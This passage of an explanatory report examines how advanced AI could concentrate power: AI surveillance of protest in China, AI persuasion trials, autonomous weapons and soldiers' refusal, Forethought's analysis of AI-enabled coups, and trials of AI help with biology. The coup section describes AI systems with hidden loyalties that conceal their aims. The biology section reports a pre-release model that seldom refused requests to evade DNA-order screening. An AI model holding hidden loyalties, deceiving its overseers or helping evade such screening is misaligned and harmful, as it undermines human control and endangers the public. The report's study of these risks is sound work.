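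The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about half. Police departments that bought more AI may also have changed in other ways that made protests less likely. Chinese media are censored, though Beraja and colleagues argue that censors usually leave local unrest alone, and they found similar patterns for more and less sensitive events. The study cannot separate fear from arrests, because the data look the same whether a potential protester stayed home out of fear or was arrested beforehand. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

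The research did find signs that surveillance can sustain itself. Police hired fewer people in the year after buying face recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

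A government can also punish opponents without arresting them. Xu describes how Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had signed a petition to remove him from office in 2004, then distributed their names to government offices in an easy-to-use computer program. This required no AI, because the voters had identified themselves by signing. The earnings of people on the list later fell by 5%, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

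### Persuasion

Persuasion could make force unnecessary for some purposes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders raised agreement relative to the control group, and how much more AI raised it.

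| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had good reason to try hard, since they chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the later round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but they improved so little that it could have been due to chance.

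AI won largely because it could supply more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A government would have no reason to impose these limits on its own system, so they would not protect people outside a laboratory.

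Conversations with AI also changed what people did. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. It was particularly good at persuading opponents. Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans.

Changing someone's opinion of a policy falls far short of making them obey. The participants had agreed to have a conversation, whereas citizens can ignore a government chatbot. The researchers also measured opinions straight after the discussion, when the arguments were fresh and nobody had yet replied to them. In a democracy, rival parties could use AI too, and some of their effects would cancel out. A dictatorship could block rival systems, and would gain most if its citizens already relied on a state-approved AI for everyday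 help. The AI in the experiments was instructed to persuade by providing information, not by exploiting what it knew about a person's private life, so the results do not show how much surveillance would add.

### The dictator's information problem

To arrest their opponents, dictators have to know what people think, but fear gives people a reason to hide it. The economist Timur Kuran called this concealment preference falsification. Because of it, dictators face constant threats from the public but have difficulty identifying their opponents, as Xu (2022) describes in a paper on China's social credit system.

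In June 1989, months before East Germany's regime collapsed, a Stasi report counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew a great deal about the organisers, but much less about how many apparently obedient citizens would join them once it seemed safe. This is hard to predict because a small mistake about one person can make the whole forecast wrong. In Granovetter's imagined crowd of 100, one person riots unprompted, a second joins after seeing one rioter, a third after seeing two, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the police believe the second person is waiting for two rioters, they will expect one rioter and get 100.

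Officials make the problem worse when they report what their superiors want to hear. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated harvests, and the state took grain that villages needed to survive. Tens of millions of people died in the famine.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in their 2022 essay *Spirals of Delusion* that AI may reinforce the errors autocracies make, because it learns from data that fear and politics have distorted. Suppose a government trains a system on past arrests to recognise disloyal people. The system learns whom the police chose to arrest, so a dissident whom nobody suspected appears in the data as loyal, and the system learns that people like her pose no threat. The police then search where the system directs them, find some offences there, and take the new arrests as proof that it works. In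 a democracy, elections and a free press would expose some of these mistakes.

The usual reply is that private behaviour is harder to fake than public speech. Anyone can applaud a leader, but few people can go for years without phoning their friends, searching for what worries them or spending money on what they value. Xu points out that digital surveillance also depends less on human agents, who may be biased or may denounce innocent people out of malice. An AI in the capital could read the original messages instead of a local official's summary.

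The reply is more convincing about finding organisers than about judging the mood of a country. Phone records can show that ten people meet every Thursday, but not whether ten thousand others would follow them into the street. Those others may not know themselves until it happens. People also change their private behaviour once they know about the surveillance, as the Wikipedia figures suggest. But most of Wikipedia's readers kept reading, so an observer could still have learned a good deal from the records.

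Xu accepts that arresting opponents early may teach others to hide their views, which would make the ruler's information worse over time. He expects rulers to respond by making repression less visible, perhaps publicising a few cases as a warning while keeping the surveillance secret. Two of the routes to control therefore conflict. Fear works best when people believe someone is always watching, but that belief also makes them behave less honestly. AGI would ease the conflict if it could infer opinions from behaviour that people do not think to hide, or draw them out in private conversation. No published evidence establishes how well it could do this with people who had learned to be careful.

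The information problem gives ordinary people only limited protection. It makes a ruler more likely to adopt bad policies and to be surprised by a revolt, but the police can still arrest organisers they have correctly identified. A badly informed ruler may also arrest more innocent people.

### Surveillance as protection

Some people defend mass surveillance by arguing that it may one day be the only way to prevent mass killing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Punishing attackers afterwards would be useless, so the state would have to stop nearly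 all of them in advance.

Suppose a million people could each build such a weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63% a year. Surveillance that stopped 99% of attacks would reduce this to about 1% a year, but the chance of an attack within a century would still be about 63%.

Bostrom describes an extreme system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He does not recommend building it now, and he recognises that a tyrant could abuse it. He argues only that if a black ball appears and nothing else can contain it, a society that cannot carry out very thorough preventive policing may not survive.

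Past programmes give mixed support to the idea that surveillance prevents attacks. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reported on the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Later that year it judged another programme, which targeted particular foreigners abroad, to be valuable. These findings favour watching suspects over watching everyone, although the telephone programme recorded only who called whom, and AI could now analyse what people say as well.

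Would-be mass killers are much rarer than protest organisers, so false alarms would be an even bigger problem in the search for them. Surveillance also offers little protection against people the state trusts. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

A narrower alternative to watching whole populations is to control dangerous materials and equipment. That would work for a weapon that needs a rare ingredient or a specialised machine, but not for Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made from common materials. His argument therefore depends on whether such a weapon is possible, and it justifies searching only for people who are trying to build one.

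In principle, a government could limit an AI system to that search and have it delete everything else. An AI might protect privacy better than human listeners, who remember what they hear and may gossip about it. But the same system could look for strike organisers as soon as someone changed its instructions. The public would need a reliable way to know its instructions, and someone outside the government would need the power to block a change.

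## Armed force that does not need soldiers

A ruler can use surveillance to find out who is organising a protest, but somebody still has to arrest them, and if a crowd gathers anyway, somebody has to disperse it. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police for this. The claim that AGI would free them from that need is an argument in four steps:

1. A ruler needs soldiers and police to use force against the population.
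2. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on their own people.
3. Such refusals have decided the outcome of uprisings.
4. Machines would not refuse unless someone built them to.

If all this is true, a ruler with enough armed machines could survive an uprising that would have brought down a ruler with a human army. Hardly anyone disputes that soldiers sometimes refuse orders, but political scientists are less sure how much this affects whether a ruler falls. No government is known to have machines that could replace its army or police.

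### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, uses almost the same definition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how such a weapon works: a person activates it, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape or speed, and it applies force when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle.

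Neither definition requires AI. The ICRC counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons, because a mine explodes in response to whoever steps on it, while the Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive. Both organisations classify a weapon by whether a person or the weapon itself chooses the target. A missile that steers itself to a tank is not autonomous under either definition if a person chose the tank.

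| Type of system | Who or what selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI that advises on targets | A person, helped by software | Lavender, the Israeli system described earlier |
| Remotely piloted drone | A person, who also steers and fires | Most small attack drones in Ukraine |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A person, after which the weapon can guide itself | A missile that homes in on a chosen tank |
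| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while a person watches and can stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
| Unsupervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | A drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them |

The Pentagon also lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. This rule can be hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area and attack whatever tanks they find, it is unclear whether a person chose those targets.

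How many people a weapon needs matters as much for soldiers' refusal as whether it counts as autonomous. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, who can refuse to fire just as a soldier in the street can. A drone that flies itself but waits for approval to attack also needs a willing person, though one person could approve the attacks of many drones. Even without autonomous weapons, a ruler could therefore reduce the number of people who have a chance to refuse. Approval can also become a formality, as the reported 20-second checks in the Lavender case suggest.

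### When soldiers refuse

The best-known evidence that refusals matter comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared major violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that this is partly because nonviolent campaigns are better at persuading a government's supporters, including its security forces, to change sides. Soldiers do not have to fight an unarmed crowd to protect themselves, as they would an armed rebellion.

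In *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), which covers more than 100 nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth writes that defections by security forces greatly increased a campaign's chance of success. Defection can mean anything from disobeying an order to joining the other side. Chenoweth told Harvard's Belfer Center that the size of a crowd matters because it can provoke defections, and gave the example of Serbia in 2000, where Slobodan Milošević fell after claiming to have won an election.

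These findings do not prove that defections cause success. Soldiers may also abandon a government because they can see that it is losing. An officer who expects the president to fall within days has a strong reason not to commit a crime for him. Defections and success would then occur together even if the government would have fallen without them.

More recent work is more cautious. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) say the evidence that nonviolent campaigns increase defections is limited and mixed. They think this is partly because researchers have combined very different kinds of disloyalty in one measure. When they separated these kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns made large-scale shifts of loyalty more likely, but only for some of them.

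Chenoweth and Shay report in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful since 2001. Governments evidently survived more of them even though they still relied on human soldiers. Even when soldiers defect and bring down a ruler, democracy may not follow. The Egyptian army abandoned Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and overthrew his elected successor two years later.

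### Leipzig and Beijing in 1989

Two confrontations in 1989 show how refusing orders can succeed or fail. The East German authorities assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen for the Leipzig march of 9 October. A local newspaper had printed a militia commander's threat to defend socialism with weapons, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. But some militiamen refused to report for duty, and three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm.

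The city's acting party leader, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, who was responsible for security in the national leadership, promised to call back. Without waiting, Hackenberg ordered his forces to hold back unless the crowd attacked them. The march was nearly over by the time Krenz rang. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Nobody gave the order to shoot in Leipzig that night, so the soldiers never had to refuse it. Officials doubted that their forces would obey, and none of them wanted to be responsible for a massacre. A robot army would have removed the doubt about obedience, but Hackenberg would still have had to decide whether to use it.

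The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, but crowds of residents blocked the army's trucks and the troops withdrew. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his soldiers into the city, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison. On the night of 3 June, troops from several parts of China, including the 38th Army under its new commander, fought their way to Tiananmen Square and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

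Refusals can fail partly because a ruler may have more commanders than needed. Suppose a ruler needs ten particular commanders and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the ruler instead has 20 commanders and needs any five of them, the chance that at least five obey is over 99%, even if each has only a 50% chance of obeying. China's leaders were closer to the second case, since they had a very large army and could replace anyone who refused.

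Commanders watch each other when deciding whether to obey, so one refusal may lead to many, or an early show of obedience may persuade the rest to go along. This makes the outcome hard to predict, so a ruler may prefer to negotiate. A ruler with sole control of a machine force would face much less of this uncertainty.

Historical evidence supports a limited version of the argument that soldiers restrain rulers by refusing orders. Refusals have helped decide some uprisings, and fear of them has probably prevented some massacres. But they are not dependable, and a ruler who can choose among many units may need only a few that obey. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove this safeguard, although it already fails quite often.

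### AI-enabled coups

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders also protects governments from coups, because plotters need troops willing to carry them out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if plotters no longer needed soldiers' cooperation. It considers AI far more capable than today's, able to outperform the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development and to control robots that fully replace soldiers. It identifies three risk factors.

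The most direct route to a coup is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A president might insist that military robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The designers might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling what happens when the two conflict. Nobody would need to be planning a coup at that point. During a war or an emergency, officials might also deploy the robots before anyone had fixed this problem.

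An AI system might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the army while really serving someone else. Experiments have already shown that AI can conceal its aims, but Forethought describes the deception possible today as basic and easy to discover. The danger would grow if one company's AI became much better than anything its inspectors had. Detection methods will also improve, so hidden loyalties might still be discovered.

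The last risk factor is exclusive access to very capable AI. If everybody could use it, the plotters' opponents would have equally good advice and could counter the plot. But AI companies may keep their most dangerous systems from the public, and if AI takes over the work of developing new AI, most of a company's employees may lose access too. A few executives or officials could then have far better help than anyone trying to stop them.

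Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are best placed to exploit these conditions. A head of state can claim a legal right to obedience. A company's leaders may control how its systems are trained, and in the most extreme scenario they could build an automated arms industry without the government noticing. They would need factories and supplies on a scale that is hard to hide, and robots that can run the factories with very little human help.

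Davidson and his colleagues include established democracies in their warning because these countries are protected partly by their soldiers' attitudes. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An army of machines would have whatever loyalties its designers gave it, however long the country had been a democracy. The United States also has many of the leading AI companies, so the necessary technology might appear in a democracy first.

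The plotters would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening, so the danger could arrive long before the army is fully automated. This is one of the less certain parts of the argument. In many coups the rest of the army stayed in its barracks because it believed the plotters had already won, or did not want to fight fellow soldiers. Human troops might be less reluctant to destroy robots that one man had sent to arrest the government.

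A leader could also use AI to take power gradually, without military robots. Civil servants can delay an order they think is illegal or tell a newspaper. If a president replaced the staff of an electoral commission with obedient software, fewer people could object to a false count. Elected leaders in several countries have already weakened courts and election authorities without AI, so this route requires fewer technical advances than a coup by robots.

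No one has staged an AI-enabled coup, and the researchers rely on reasoning and invented scenarios to show how one might happen. Their case is strongest as a warning about how governments should set up military AI before they depend on it. The likelihood of such a coup depends mainly on whether machines can do the work of soldiers.

### How far military autonomy has come

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly machines can take over dangerous work at the front. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. Soldiers still made the decision to attack, but they controlled the machines from a safe distance.

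Much of the autonomy in the war between Russia and Ukraine is for navigation and the last part of a drone's flight. Both sides jam the radio link between drones and their pilots, so engineers have built drones that can continue towards a target after losing the signal. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their course without a radio link, use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact.

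The Russian V2U drone appears to go further. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous weapon after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. This account comes from Russia's enemy, and it is hard to tell from wreckage what a drone did on its own. The autonomy of Turkish Kargu-2 drones has also been disputed since 2021, when a United Nations report described their use against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, but the manufacturer disagrees.

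Whether a weapon is autonomous can also change from one day to the next. The American company Anduril makes the Altius, a drone that can recognise and track targets by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether the drone should attack. A military could remove that requirement by changing its procedures and perhaps some software. Outsiders who count drones therefore learn little about how many choose their own targets.

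The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on them did not require a "human in the loop". The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

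In a July 2026 review, Just Security found no public reports of the US military using fully autonomous weapons offensively. But official plans now allow for them. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The guidance anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and states that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is always involved in critical decisions.

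In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin limited operations. The president may be able to create the command himself, but the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The US Army separately plans to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats to field them by fiscal 2028.

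Such deadlines do not reliably predict what will work. An earlier Pentagon programme, Replicator, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but according to press reports it delivered only hundreds.

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. In September 2025, the army paraded armed ground robots, large underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft through Beijing. The parade showed that these machines exist, but not whether they work in battle or who would choose their targets. There is too little public evidence to say whether China is ahead of the United States in developing such weapons.

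Most autonomous weapons in service do a much narrower job than soldiers. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and usually keep civilians away from the area. A person can almost always intervene. Putting down an uprising would require machines to operate among crowds, guard buildings and take prisoners. A drone can kill a protester, but it cannot search a flat or put someone in a police van. The machines known to exist in late 2026 could not have replaced the 8,000 men in Leipzig.

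### What machine forces would still depend on

Unreliability is a serious problem for any army that uses autonomous weapons. The ICRC considers them inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because enemies try to hack and deceive them and because they are used in situations that nobody tested. A weapon that works well against tanks in a desert may fail in a city. The Pentagon's list of possible causes of failure includes software errors, decoys and false signals.

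A ruler who wants to frighten a population may accept many of these failures, since killing the wrong protester can still frighten the others. But mistakes could also threaten the ruler if robots shot at the palace guard or killed the children of officials whose support the government still needs. He could tolerate more mistakes as machines took over more work and he relied on fewer people.

Jamming gives limited protection against drones. It is most effective against a drone that needs a radio link to its pilot, so it gives armies a reason to build drones that do not need one. In Ukraine, both sides also use drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect. Protesters are unlikely to have powerful jammers, but army units that opposed a coup would, so jamming matters more in a fight between parts of the armed forces than in the suppression of a crowd.

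Machines also need people to supply and repair them. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Small drones need far fewer, but somebody has to make them, charge their batteries and load their explosives. Mechanics, lorry drivers and factory workers could refuse to help a ruler who was killing civilians.

A refusal by mechanics and factory workers would usually take effect more slowly than a refusal by soldiers. Soldiers who will not shoot at a crowd can prevent a massacre that evening, but drones that are already charged can still fly if the mechanics go on strike. A coup may need only a few days of force, so these workers are a better check on a long dictatorship than on the initial seizure of power. The check would weaken further if robots could do the repairs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs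 $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1. Those robots cannot yet do most of a mechanic's job, so the estimate is little guide to when an army could do without mechanics.

Divided command could be a stronger protection. If no single person could direct enough machines to overpower the rest, a plotter would again need accomplices, who might refuse. Forethought recommends this, along with buying military AI from several independent suppliers so that a hidden loyalty or fault in one supplier's systems does not affect the whole force. Requiring several officials to approve any attack inside the country would have a similar effect, but its value would depend on who could appoint and dismiss them. A president with that power could replace any official who refused, as China's leaders replaced General Xu.

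Dividing security forces does not always help the public. The Peace Science Digest summarises research on countries whose security forces are split into specialised bodies. In an average country facing an opposition campaign, security forces had an estimated 76% chance of defecting in a given year if they were little divided, and a 14% chance if they were moderately divided. Many rulers create separate guards and police forces so that no general can overthrow them, and this seems to make the forces less likely to side with protesters. Divided forces can check a ruler only if the people in charge of each part are independent of that ruler, so several robot forces that all answered to one president would provide no check.

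### Machines that could refuse

Autonomous weapons might in principle protect civilians better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could follow the laws of war more faithfully than people because they need not act out of fear or anger. A robot would not loot a house or take revenge for a dead friend. If its designers had trained it never to fire on an unarmed crowd, threats of prison would not make it fire, and it would not have carried out the orders that many of the soldiers in Beijing obeyed.

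The best reply to the claim that machines would make repression easier is that designers choose whether machines obey, and can build them to refuse some orders. That is correct, but the people who buy the machines may not want them to refuse. A government planning to fire on protesters would hardly pay for robots that would not do it. Even a government with no such plans might worry that the enemy would trick its robots into refusing lawful orders in battle, for instance by dressing soldiers as civilians.

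It is also hard to specify which orders a robot should refuse. An order to fire on a peaceful crowd is an easy case, but in a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may each claim to be the lawful government and order the army to arrest the other. Human soldiers will guess differently about who is right, which at least makes it harder for either side to use the whole army. Thousands of robots with the same software would probably all reach the same answer. If that answer was wrong, or if somebody had altered the software beforehand, there would be no dissenting unit to stop them.

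A mixed force, in which robots could refuse clearly unlawful orders and human officers could stop the robots, would avoid some of this danger. An attack on civilians would then happen only if both safeguards failed. However, Forethought reported in 2025 that existing military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and that its operators were responsible for obeying the law. If an army replaced those operators before it had machines that could refuse unlawful orders, nobody below the commander would be able to stop an unlawful attack.

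## Weapons that general AI could help to invent or build

Building an advanced weapon takes scientists and engineers, who are harder to find than soldiers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed at least 13 people, had money, laboratories and university-trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 killed nobody. Joy feared that knowledge alone would one day be enough for such groups, and AGI could supply a great deal of it.

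Writers on the subject make three separate claims about what would follow.

| Claim | Who would gain | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps more people make known weapons | Individuals and small groups with little training | Trials that compare novices with and without AI |
| AI invents new weapons | Governments and well-funded teams that already employ experts | Tests of whether AI can do the work of the rarest specialists |
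| AI gives one state a decisive lead over the others | Whoever controls the best AI | How long rivals need to catch up, and whether nuclear deterrence still protects them |

Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. For example, a student's failure to grow cells with a chatbot's help shows little about what a government laboratory could do with the same chatbot.

### Helping novices make known weapons

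Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do a dangerous task with AI than with other tools, such as a search engine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy.

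Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group would succeed. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

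AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% grew human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also started more of the tasks and generally got further. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step of a longer project would not be valid, because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, and the same model estimated an improvement of only 1.3 times across the core tasks.

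The trial's main limitation is that its participants used models from the summer of 2025, and by October 2026 nobody had published a comparable trial with newer ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's November 2026 model scored about 61% on a practical virology test, on which the typical expert scores 21.6%. OpenAI's o3, which participants in the trial could use, had scored about 44% on the test in 2025. The models in the trial could therefore already outscore experts on the test but did little to help novices, so a higher score does not prove that the newer model would help them more.

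The trial gives some support to the usual objection to fears of AI-assisted bioweapons, which is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that people learn by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But a lack of hands-on skill was not the novices' only obstacle. SecureBio and the research institute RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models, which often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Developers can probably correct bad advice much faster than they can teach a novice to handle cells.

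The trial's researchers also supplied the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the United States recently introduced new rules on such orders. SecureBio tests whether AI will help someone evade this screening. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2% of requests for such help, although earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI corrected this before release, and the versions with full safeguards refused every request.

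### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate their models separately for help with known weapons and for help with new ones.

| Developer | Threshold for known weapons | Threshold for new weapons | Recent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background | CB-2: could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Mythos 5.1, September 2026: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached |
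| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats | Critical: lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: High |

These ratings seem to conflict with the trial, since both companies now treat their best models as useful to novices. The models are newer, but the companies are also cautious and apply the stricter safeguards when they cannot rule out the danger, without waiting for laboratory proof.

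The ratings for new weapons are less certain. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 document on Mythos 5, calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's rating of its November model and doubts that the model should be rated Critical in biology, but is not confident.

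A model that falls short of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold might still greatly help the weapons programme of a government that already employs good scientists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded the threshold in 2026. It used to concern help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Now a model meets it only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording describes a higher bar.

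Outsiders struggle to check these judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of the evidence came from labour-intensive tests, and that Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for CB-2 since May. The companies choose many of the tests, keep some results secret for good reasons, and earn money from releasing the models.

The danger also depends on who can use a model and which questions it will answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to approved organisations. It is the same underlying model as the widely available GPT-6 Astra, with looser limits on its answers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9% of the questions and answered 78% correctly, while Astra refused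 29% and answered 63% correctly. Someone who stole a copy of Astra could try to remove its limits altogether.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The same work can often support a vaccine, so this does not prove that anyone was making a weapon, but it suggests that developers should worry about approved organisations and trained scientists as well as novices.

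### Inventing new weapons

AI can already design simple viruses that do not exist in nature. The presenter of RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) calls this a warning sign, but notes that the viruses infect bacteria, not people. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. The researchers had to build and test about 300 designs to find those 16, which they could do quickly because bacteria grow overnight in a dish.

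A weapon meant for people would be much harder to test, which is one of the better objections to the claim that AI will soon invent new ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but they expect less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, so mathematics and software would advance faster than drug development. Better simulations might reduce the number of experiments, but somebody would still have to check their accuracy.

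OpenAI recently asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed, would suggest new biological threats. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats (OpenAI's report, quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The experts used short, open-ended requests to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge. The result is therefore reassuring about amateurs looking for ideas, but less so about national laboratories, which would ask better questions and are more likely to invent a new weapon.

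There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, bought the materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

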